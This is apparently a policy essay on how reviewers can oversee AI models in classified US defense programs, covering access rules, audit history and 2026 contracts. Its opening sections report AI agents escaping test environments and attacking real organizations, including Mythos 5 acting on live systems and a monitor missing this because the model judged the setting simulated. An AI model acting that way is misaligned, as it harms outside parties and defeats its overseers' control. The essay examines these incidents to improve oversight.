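Two experiments with Mythos 5 supported the change. In the first, researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79 percent of it likely to come from real systems. The model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent that way during the incident. In the second, the researchers changed the evidence at points in the transcript and re-ran the model from there. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote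 that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, much as before. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet.

A reviewer needs the model itself to run experiments like these, because a transcript records only one course of events. Outside investigators do not always get that access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, and OpenAI had limited them to seven questions agreed in advance.

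Automated reviewers can have the same trouble with transcripts. Anthropic tested a new AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as not real.

A reviewer can also receive an incomplete set of transcripts from people who believe it is complete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff found these runs, which included the fourth incident, in August while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. Since the company that ran the tests overlooked some of them,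 a reviewer should be cautious about relying on a selection made by the test team.

An incident at AISI shows why a reviewer also needs to know which settings were deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Better configuration checks might have prevented the four earlier incidents, but not this one, because the testers intended the model to have internet access. They needed tighter limits on what it could reach.

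*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI incident using simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is a sensible rule for a reviewer of secret programs, who may be unable to find out what the model would have done outside the test.

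In a classified program, a contractor might build the test environment, network administrators might keep its settings, and the test team might have the transcripts, all on separate access lists. The reviewer should ask for a list of every run, including failed and discarded ones, with the network settings that applied to each. The list need not contain many secrets, and it would show her which transcripts she is missing.

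### What the users plan to do

Test results mean little until someone compares the tests with the planned use. Anthropic's usual pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of the severe misbehavior that later occurred. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had conflicting signs of whether it was real and no solution within the exercise's limits. A test team that does not know how people will use a model is even more likely to leave out an important situation.

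The people who will use a model usually know what data and tools they will connect to it. They also write its instructions, whose details can matter a great deal. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task when it was close to taking a harmful action. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

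Suppose the officers assure a reviewer that they will instruct the planning tool to stay within authorized systems. That assurance would be true whether they gave the instruction once, at the start of a ten-hour job, or before every step. The reviewer would have to read the instructions to know which.

The instructions also contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's mistake. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A reviewer would need to know whether a military unit's instructions make clear who has authorized what, and whether the model can check.

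Safeguards are another part of the plan. The models in these tests ran without the software that normally blocks dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic found that one version of this software would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A military unit might have good reasons to switch such software off, for example if it uses the model for cyber defense. A reviewer could then learn little about the unit's version from commercial tests that included the safeguards.

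A program may also change its AI supplier after a review. The Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). After such a change, the officers and their tasks may stay the same, but the training data, internals and test results are those of a new model, so approval of the old one does not carry over.

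### Training one model on several compartments

Vincent also reports that US officials described early use of "military-tuned" advanced models. These models may not have been trained on classified material, since a company can use unclassified manuals to tune a model for military work. But the Pentagon has discussed training models on classified material.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the article's opening, which warns that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Until then, according to The Decoder, models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data,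 require clearances for company staff to see it, and try unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the trained models as separate versions for military use, so the classified data should not reach the companies' public models.

According to a summary by daily.dev, experts think leaks to the public internet are manageable, but controlling what a model passes between military departments with different clearances is harder.

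Training a model to predict the text in its data can leave it able to reproduce some of that text. The weights do not store each document separately with a label showing who may read it. An analyst admitted to one compartment could therefore ask a question and get an answer drawn from another, perhaps without the analyst or the model's operators noticing.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI systems. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If her AI assistant had learned from every report in the agency, she could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. Raymond said that such an assistant would end compartmentalization.

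Such a model is also harder to review. To find out whether it leaks, the reviewer has to question it and recognize any secret that appears in its answers. With ten compartments, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways for a secret to pass from one compartment to a user admitted only to another. Each compartment's staff could test for its secrets by questioning the model through an outsider's account. But a tester looking for one compartment's secrets might get another's instead, and might not recognize them. The safest testers would be people admitted to all ten compartments, and a program might have very few of them.

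### Three ways to keep the secrets apart

A program could train a separate copy of the model for each compartment. A copy cannot reveal secrets it never learned, so a reviewer admitted to one compartment could test that compartment's copy without seeing material from the others. But each copy would need its own review, because the extra training could change each one's behavior differently. The program would also lose much of the benefit of training on secrets, since no copy could connect facts from two compartments.

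As a compromise, the program can keep one shared model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, on each compartment's material. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one such system, AdapterSwap, which assigns different adapters to different access levels and combines the right ones when the model runs. An analyst admitted to two compartments would get the adapters for both.

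The reviewer would then have to check both the adapters and the software that selects them. She would also have to consider combinations, because two adapters might behave differently together than apart. Ten adapters can form 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, although a program would probably use only a few of them. *Permit* (2026), a paper on a different method of access control, similarly criticizes designs that keep separate modules because the work of maintaining them grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subject areas.

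Some researchers have tried to avoid separate parts by training one model to answer or refuse according to the user's role. This protects the secrets less well, because they are still in the weights and only the model's behavior keeps them from being disclosed. The task is also difficult for a model because the same question may need a different answer for each user, and current models have no built-in mechanism for that, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

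The test results so far are discouraging. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark called OrgAccess, on which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules. The paper also warns that models may appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed rules. Newer models may well do better, but OrgAccess uses invented organizations, so even a high score would be limited evidence of how a model would handle real compartments.

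Lamerton and Roger's results are a further reason for doubt. Their five questioning techniques found nothing until the auditor knew whom the hidden loyalty served. They were looking for planted behavior rather than leaked secrets, but a model that refuses every question in a leak test could similarly still reveal a secret to a user who asks differently.

Retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights because the model never trains on the documents. In the systems German describes, an analyst might ask for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library that contains only documents she may see, and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers. The model uses them to write its answer. Her library contains no documents on China, so the model would have none to use if she asked about it.

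This design is the easiest of the three to review in pieces. A reviewer with no access to any compartment could test the model, since its weights contain none of the program's secrets. She could test the search software with invented documents, to see whether a user ever receives a document from the wrong library. She would need access to a compartment only to check how the model handles that compartment's real documents. Some risks would remain, such as a clerk filing a report in the wrong library. The model might be less useful than one trained on the classified documents, which may be why the Pentagon is interested in training.

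But retrieval systems can also leave reviewers without records. German reports that operators often set them to erase questions and answers when a session ends, so that no secrets stay in the system's memory. After an accident, those records might be the only evidence of what the analyst asked, which documents the model received and what it answered. A program that wants both secrecy and a usable record could store the logs for reviewers in the compartment they came from.

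## Who may inspect a special-access program

If the military planning tool belonged to a special-access program, its reviewer would need permission to see almost any of the program's evidence. Several outside bodies already inspect these programs, mostly for waste, lawbreaking and security lapses, or to check that a weapon works. Their record is still a good guide to how a safety reviewer would fare.

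The Department of Defense's current rules are in two documents that took effect on September 12, 2024. The directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), assigns responsibilities, and the instruction, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), sets out the procedures.

### How a program starts

A special-access program begins when a senior official requests protection for new information. The request goes to the Pentagon's central office for such programs, which opens a temporary project, and the official has 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the information in plain language, explain why ordinary classified handling would not protect it, and set criteria for ending the protection. A working group from across the Defense Department reviews the plan.

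The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides whether to create a program for anything "new and novel" or a new *umbrella*, a top-level group of related programs. The central office's director can approve other compartments within an existing umbrella. A project normally ends automatically if nobody decides within 210 days. The plan does not have to cover safety or name outside reviewers, although the official could add both.

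Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting a special-access program. The instruction restates this waiting period only for new umbrella programs, though it counts every compartment as a separate program.

The annual report on costs and milestones is due by March 1. By February 1, the secretary of defense must also report any new programs, justify their special status, estimate their total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or missions. The committees normally get 14 days' notice before the Pentagon declassifies and publishes information about a program. A committee could at least learn from these reports that a secret AI program exists.

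### Who controls the list

The central office keeps a single database of everyone admitted to the Pentagon's special-access programs, but nothing like it existed in the 1980s. In May 1988 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon created these programs. GAO found that the Pentagon could not determine how many it had. No central office knew about all of them, and the Pentagon, citing security, kept no complete list. Officials also justified special status by pointing to a program's sensitivity without showing that normal security was inadequate.

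Someone already admitted to a program must nominate each newcomer. An approving official then decides whether the nominee has a need to know and will contribute to the program's "execution or oversight". Because oversight counts as a contribution, reviewers do not have to claim that they are helping to build anything.

However, the approving official may not be neutral. In the Pentagon's more tightly held programs, called Strategic Enabler programs, the program's own manager can approve access for Pentagon staff. A Pentagon reviewer might therefore need a nomination from one insider and approval from the manager whose work she is reviewing. The deputy secretary or the central office's director decides on access for people from Congress, the courts or other agencies.

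A few people have access to all of the Pentagon's special-access programs without having to ask for each one, because they hold positions on a list that the deputy secretary approves each year. Neither document reserves such a position for a safety reviewer.

### Congress

Members of the defense committees may have access to all the programs their committee oversees, except waived ones. Members of the intelligence committees may see only those that the Pentagon has designated as intelligence programs. Other members of Congress need the approval of the central office's director, who first consults senior members of the defense committees. If one of those members objects, the secretary or deputy secretary decides.

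The rules for staff are stricter. On each committee, one professional staff member from each party may have access to all of the committee's non-waived programs, and members' personal staff are not allowed access. A senator would therefore have very few people to ask for help with a difficult safety argument.

For a waived program, the instruction allows access only to the committee's chair, its senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager. Anyone else needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. If the program were building an AI model, the committee might have no one with access who could judge the technical evidence. A senior Pentagon committee must, however, consider each year whether every waived program still needs that status.

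The Pentagon also controls who brings information to Congress. Its employees must notify the central office before briefing a member, and contractors may not give Congress any program material without the director's approval. An engineer at an AI company who was worried about a model would need that approval unless a whistleblower law protected the disclosure.

Congress has the strongest recourse of any outside reviewer because it can refuse to fund a program. Title 10, §119a of the U.S. Code also bars the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from ending the defense committees' access to classified programs that the committees could see when the defense authorization act for 2022 became law.

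### The Pentagon's own auditors and testers

The Pentagon's inspector general, who cannot be a member of the armed forces, investigates waste and wrongdoing in the department. Inspectors general usually have a legal right to their agency's records, but the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* places an unusual restriction on this one. It gives the secretary of defense authority over any audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or "other matters" whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category could include almost any special-access program.

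The secretary can stop such an audit, but the inspector general must then report this to Congress. This is close to *access by right*, which is access that a law or charter guarantees to a reviewer and that only a named official can refuse, through a formal decision. This matters for proposals to create an inspector general for a government AI project, because a secretary who blocks an audit has to expect questions about it.

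The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own audit agencies, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency checks what contractors charge. The directive gives these agencies no comparable guarantee. It directs the central office to run a process that lets auditors see the information their duties require while "limiting the need for detailed briefings". This may work well for an auditor checking invoices, but it suits a safety reviewer less well, because she often cannot know in advance which details matter. At Oak Ridge, for example, nobody would have thought to brief an inspector about the boxes behind the wall.

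The officials who approve access can refuse an auditor or take a long time to decide. Neither document sets out an appeal process. An auditor would presumably have to complain up the chain of command, which for a service auditor leads to the same service that runs the program.

GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) examined about 30 programs that were developing or buying weapons and found that auditors had trouble getting their staff admitted in time. By then, the secretary of defense had reaffirmed support for the inspector general's access. The Air Force and Navy had not been sending the Pentagon the annual reports on security and audits that its rules required.

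GAO recommended a yearly report to the secretary on organizations that broke the rules. The Pentagon refused and promised instead to report "as needed". GAO objected that such reports had not come often enough in the past. It eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is probably the closest equivalent to a safety reviewer. This official oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. A separate statute gives the director access to the department's records for this purpose, and the director can take a dispute directly to the secretary. The directive adds only that the director identifies which special-access acquisition programs to oversee, in coordination with the special-access offices of the under secretaries for research and for acquisition.

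The director therefore depends on those offices to learn about programs whose existence is secret, and the offices could delay a review without refusing any request. The directive also refers only to acquisition programs, so it is unclear whether the director would oversee an AI model that an intelligence or operations program had borrowed or adapted.

### GAO's access at the Pentagon

GAO works for Congress, so nobody at the Pentagon can order it to drop an audit. But its staff still need admission to each program. In July 2010 the Pentagon issued a new version of its directive, *DoDD 5205.07* (2010). The nonprofit Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the new rule in *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*. GAO staff "shall be granted" access if they have the right clearance and the director of the central office agrees, after consulting senior members of a defense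 or intelligence committee. The previous version did not mention GAO.

The 2024 instruction is worded more weakly than the 2010 rule. Pentagon officials "may," rather than "shall," grant GAO staff access for specific projects. The director must first consult the leaders of the defense committees, unless a law has already assigned GAO the work. The change in wording probably matters less than it seems, because GAO's access already depended on the director's agreement under the 2010 rule.

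GAO's main recourse is Congress, which can require an audit by law and so remove the need for consultation. GAO can also generally sue for records an agency withholds, though not for records of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It has often obtained access without a dispute. FAS notes that GAO has long had access to highly sensitive Pentagon programs and has published many reports on them, including unclassified ones.

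### GAO at the intelligence agencies

GAO has had much less success at the CIA. It told Congress in *Central Intelligence Agency* (2001) that it had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s, having stopped because the CIA did not provide enough information for it to do its job. GAO later decided not to press the issue, partly because Congress had seldom asked for such audits and GAO's own resources were limited. It had most success when it asked for assessments of foreign threats and the CIA did not regard the request as oversight.

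In 2010, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access, and the director issued them the following year. McClanahan (2022) quotes them in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*. Under these rules, agencies generally may not give GAO information for an audit of core intelligence work if that information falls within the responsibility of the congressional intelligence committees. Core work includes collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding.

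The CIA's regulation applies this limit even when an intelligence committee has asked GAO to do the audit. The CIA sends the restricted material directly to the committee, so the GAO auditors who know how to examine it do not see it. If an intelligence agency used an AI model to analyze secret reports, its officials could plausibly treat the model's tests as part of the agency's analytical techniques and withhold them from GAO.

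McClanahan runs a public interest law firm and was urging Congress to strengthen GAO's authority. He overstates the limits when he says GAO can investigate "basically nothing" under these rules. His own testimony cites GAO reviews of intelligence facilities and contract management, and the rules let agencies provide other information case by case. He makes a stronger point about GAO's capacity, which is that more of its employees hold clearances for Top Secret compartmented intelligence than the two intelligence committees employ in total.

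### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 was a stealth bomber designed to fly from aircraft carriers, and the Pentagon ran it as a special-access program from the beginning. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy signed a development contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988. The contract set a target cost of $3.981 billion and a ceiling price of $4.777 billion, and the companies had to pay anything above the ceiling. The first flight was scheduled for June 1990.

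The companies recorded how much planned work they finished and what it cost them, so an analyst could project the final bill. In its simplest form, the calculation is

projected cost = planned cost ÷ planned work finished per dollar spent

Suppose each dollar bought only 80 cents' worth of the planned work. The projected cost would be $3.981 billion ÷ 0.80, or about $4.98 billion, some $200 million above the ceiling. A Navy cost analyst projected an overrun of about that size in July 1989, using a weighted version of the method, and reported it in a footnote. The Pentagon comptroller's staff also raised concerns about costs and delays that August, in a draft budget document.

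The Pentagon had an office to catch this kind of problem. Abba, who was its senior analyst, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office routinely checked the cost data on large contracts but could not check the A-12's because the program was so highly classified. It got access only because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989 and a senior official wanted the review to consider costs.

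The office gained access on March 26, 1990. That day, one of Abba's colleagues looked at the data and told Gary Christle, the head of the office, that the contract was a disaster. Christle obtained access, checked the figures and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, an overrun that the Navy's managers had failed to report for months. According to the inspector general, Christle's analysis was done on March 28 and also showed the program to be at least a year behind schedule.

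John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard the estimate on April 4. He later told investigators that he thought Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" when it came to A-12 data. Betti relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the companies. An official mentioned the estimate to Cheney on April 5, but Betti did not present it as a serious warning. On April 26 Cheney announced that the program would continue. According to GAO, he told Congress that the companies would finish development within the ceiling.

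On May 31 the Navy committed more than $1.1 billion to buy six aircraft. The next day the companies admitted that the first flight would be late, they could not absorb the overrun, and the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. Betti resigned that December, and the Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991. By then the A-12 program office expected the companies' costs to reach $7.5 billion, which was about 57 percent above the ceiling and more than Christle had estimated.

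### How far secrecy was to blame

Investigators mainly blamed the managers. A Navy inquiry completed in November 1990 concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. The program manager had underestimated the importance of bad cost and manufacturing data. According to Abba, one admiral suppressed the bad news so it would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. According to FAS's summary, the inquiry found that the companies and the program manager relied on overly optimistic recovery plans rather than their own data. The inspector general accepted the inquiry's account of events and criticized Betti for not being skeptical enough.

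Secrecy was a lesser cause. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the Navy and Pentagon investigations both described cases in which the A-12's special-access status hindered or blocked oversight. In one case, the program omitted a routine performance report to Navy headquarters because the software that prepared it was on a computer at a site without clearance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among the causes, along with optimistic contractors, a protective program manager and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors. The Navy inquiry recommended fixing oversight gaps caused by security rules, and the inspector general's staff urged Cheney to address oversight of special-access programs generally.

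Secrecy explains why the office best placed to challenge the Navy's managers got the data eight months after the Navy's own analyst had spotted the overrun, but not why those managers disregarded figures they already had. Secrecy probably also made Christle easier to ignore. Betti doubted him partly because he was new to the A-12, but the program had kept his office out. With routine access since 1988, Christle could have brought Betti a year or more of worsening figures rather than a week-old estimate.

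Abba worked for Christle and plainly admires him, so he may overstate how much the office could have achieved. But the inspector general's dates support Abba's chronology. Earlier access might not have saved the aircraft, which had serious technical problems, but it might have stopped Cheney from giving Congress a false picture and the Navy from ordering six more planes.

A safety reviewer given late access to an AI program would probably be in a weaker position than Christle, who had a standard method that could turn the companies' data into an estimate within days. No equivalent calculation exists for a model's safety, so a reviewer who arrived a month before a decision might have only a suspicion with which to challenge the program's assurances.

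GAO still lacked the access it thought necessary when it prepared testimony for Congress on the program's cancellation. The Pentagon had only recently offered it restricted access.

### Shut out without secrecy

A reviewer can also lack access when nothing is classified. The Special Operations Command buys specialized equipment for units such as the Navy SEALs. A civilian office under an assistant secretary of defense is supposed to oversee those purchases. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (June 2026) found that this office could not oversee them effectively.

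In February 2025 the civilian officials asked to attend a briefing on a program they had singled out for special attention. The command's head of acquisition split the meeting into two parts and refused to admit outsiders to the second. The command said that in the first part the officials had received the same information as before. In November 2025 the officials learned of a two-day meeting about problems with Armed Overwatch, an aircraft program, only after it had ended. The command said it had kept the meeting closed because its discussions with contractors were sensitive.

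The office had other difficulties. It could use the command's online acquisition database, but the database lacked current total cost estimates for all eight of the programs GAO reviewed that were required to supply them. Only two positions in the office were dedicated to monitoring acquisitions, and the people in them actively followed 11 of more than 80 unclassified programs. Thirteen people had held the assistant secretary's job since 2017.

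GAO attributed the office's problems to understaffing and to Pentagon policy, which required the office to oversee purchases but did not specify which meetings its staff could attend or what information they could have. GAO recommended that the two sides write down clear rules for access, and the Pentagon agreed. The nine programs GAO studied in detail all had unclassified data available, so the findings don't show how much worse secrecy might make the problem. But they do suggest that a safety reviewer with every necessary clearance could still miss the meeting where engineers discuss a model's failures, because no rule required anyone to invite her.

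### The case for the present system

Defenders of the system can point out that oversight has grown a great deal. GAO's 1989 report found that the number of Pentagon audit and inspection agencies reviewing special-access programs had risen from two to eight since 1978. Congress passed the reporting law, section 119, in December 1987. The Pentagon now has the central office and the list it lacked in 1988, and it must review every year whether each program still needs special protection. The U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight of Sensitive Programs Not Covered by Other Provisions of Law* also requires yearly reports to congressional leaders on certain programs that the other reporting laws miss.

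However, adding reviewers does not always improve access. GAO published its largely encouraging report in May 1989, two months before the Navy analyst's footnote about the A-12. The report named the A-12, then known as the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, as an example of a special-access program. The reporting law was already in force. Christle's office still did not get the cost data, despite the law and the additional auditors.

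Some outside checks have also shrunk. In the 1980s the Defense Investigative Service inspected security at contractors' sites, but the Air Force and Navy increasingly wrote contracts that excluded it. Such contracts rose from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. Under the 2024 instruction, Pentagon organizations must stop using the service's modern successor for special-access programs by July 2029 and choose other security offices for inspections.

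The better argument for the system is that some limits protect lives. If an auditor's notes revealed the date of a raid, the soldiers could be killed, and a foreign agent whose name leaked could be imprisoned or executed. It is reasonable to let the secretary of defense halt an audit that would endanger an operation, particularly since the inspector general must report the decision. The CIA has a similar reason to protect its sources.

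This argument applies much more strongly to operational plans and agents' names than to cost reports or test results. Christle needed the A-12's spending data but not the details of how its stealth coating worked. A reviewer of the planning tool could likewise examine many of its test failures without learning the date of any real operation. Separating the test results from the secrets would be much harder if the program had trained the model on secret reports.

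## What reviewers of classified AI can see in 2026

The Pentagon's access rules developed around weapons like the A-12, which it commissioned and paid for from the start. Its most advanced AI comes instead from companies that train models mainly for commercial customers. The Pentagon puts a copy of a model on a classified network, where the company may be unable to see how it is used. Since June 2026 the government has also been developing secret tests for the most capable models. Officials may therefore learn of dangers that a model's developers don't know about, while the developers know things about the model that would help officials interpret the results.

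### What a developer can see after deployment

In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that once the Pentagon deployed its models, the company had no visibility into them and no technical ability to control them. It also denied having any kind of "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*, a news report on the filing. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon can test the models before deploying them.

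Anthropic had a reason to stress in its filing that it could not see or stop its models on the Pentagon's networks. It forbids customers to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. After a dispute over those limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and accused it of getting inappropriately involved in sensitive military operations. Lacking the means to interfere would help Anthropic rebut that accusation. But the Pentagon was the opposing party and could have contradicted a false account of its own networks, so the filing is probably reliable on this point.

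If it is, Anthropic could not search transcripts on a classified network the way it searched its own after its models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests. The Pentagon would have to keep the transcripts, think to search them and recognize what it found. Testing before deployment would catch some faults, but the Pentagon's testers don't start with what the developer knows about the model's training.

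Terms can also differ between agencies, so a reviewer who learns what a company can see at one agency can't assume it can see the same at another. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks codes and intercepts communications, has special arrangements with Anthropic and already uses versions of its Mythos model, according to Defense One (2026).

### The May 2026 agreements

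Anthropic's models were the first commercial models of their kind used in the Pentagon's classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that the companies will deploy their systems "for lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 networks, which handle classified data, and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle top secret and other highly sensitive data. It was unclear at the time whether all eight companies were already fully authorized to operate on these networks.

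Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. He described a mix of companies with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it can also spread the safety evidence among more organizations. One company might host a model that another trained, inside software that a third built, and all three might be unaware of the mission.

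Open-source models are a partial exception. If the Pentagon has a model's weights, its own reviewers can examine the internals without asking the developer's permission. But the developer may have no part in the deployment, in which case nobody who trained the model would be available to explain an odd result.

The number of users could be very large. In its first five months, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the move onto classified networks. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon must next train users against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. The safety of any planning tool depends partly on whether officers notice bad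 advice, and a developer that cannot see the network cannot measure this.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI negotiated for more control than Anthropic told the court it had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2, describes a model that the Pentagon can use only through the cloud. OpenAI runs the "safety stack" around it, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's use for forbidden activity). It will not supply models without safety training or install any model on "edge" devices (equipment in the field). OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

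The company has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It expects its setup to let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross them.

The conversation with the model may not contain the facts that decide whether a use is allowed. Suppose an analyst asks the model to rank 200 phone numbers by how often they contacted a suspect. The contract forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, but a classifier given only the numbers cannot identify their owners. Similarly, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a reviewer would have to know what the policy requires for that weapon and whether an officer really made the decision after reading the model's answer.

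OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is good for a drone that carries its own copy of the model but less convincing for a weapon that takes instructions over a network. Military planners would still have reason to avoid a networked weapon, because it would stop working when it lost its connection.

The cleared researchers could fill some of these gaps by asking the analysts and officers what they were doing. How much they learned would depend on the Pentagon, because a clearance alone does not give them a need-to-know. OpenAI does not define "in the loop", but it writes elsewhere in the announcement that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like advising on the technology than approving each use.

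At one extreme, the Pentagon might give reviewers only a monthly count of blocked requests. They could tell whether a classifier had become more or less strict, but not whether it was blocking the right requests. With the flagged conversations, they could identify harmless requests it had flagged, but not dangerous ones it had missed. To find those, they would need a sample of all conversations and some account of the missions behind them. For a compartmented program, an official would also have to grant them access, and they may never learn that an unacknowledged program exists.

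Even the middle arrangement would take a lot of work. If users on classified networks wrote ten million prompts and the classifiers flagged one in 1,000, the researchers would have 10,000 conversations to read. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. The conversations might also come from dozens of compartments, each with its own access list.

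The researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the model, so they are not fully independent. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms, but it would lose a large customer. Even so, the researchers may be the only people in a position to learn both how OpenAI trained the model and what the military does with it, so a program that wants someone to combine the evidence should not ignore them.

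They would also have trouble passing on what they learned. A researcher who saw the model fail during a secret operation could not show the conversation to uncleared colleagues who train the next version. She would need a *sanitized summary*, rewritten so that people outside the compartment may read it. If the failure depended on a detail of the operation, the summary might leave out the information her colleagues needed.

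The March update limits where this applies, because the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

### The dispute over refusals

The public has trouble finding out even what the contracts require. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news organization, sued to obtain the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. It received a heavily redacted contract, labeled P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The contract expanded a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. In a separate document, signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same label.

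OpenAI responded that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that the company rejected it and that the final contract does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the text came from the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the news outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

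It is hard to say who is right, but the documents are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI agreed to. A clerk could easily have released the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that a signed copy would disprove it. The companies' terms may also have changed between the February 6 signature and OpenAI's announcement of its agreement on classified deployment three weeks later.

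A model that rarely refuses requests may still be safe. An officer planning the defense of a base has good reasons to ask about explosives, and a commercial model might refuse to answer. But refusing is one way a model avoids causing harm, and a version trained to refuse less could also behave differently in other situations, so a reviewer would have to test it separately. The reviewer would first have to know that version existed, and in this case the government's lawyer could not say for certain which contract was in force.

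### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that creates the opposite problem, in which the government knows about a test but the developer may not. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

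Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define the phrase, so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own model's results.

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into one kind of military router, and tells the developer only that the model is covered. The developer could restrict the model, but could not check whether its safeguards stop that attack or find out why its own tests missed it. The NSA might not know that the training data included a manual for the router, so it might read the model's score as evidence of a broader skill than the model probably has.

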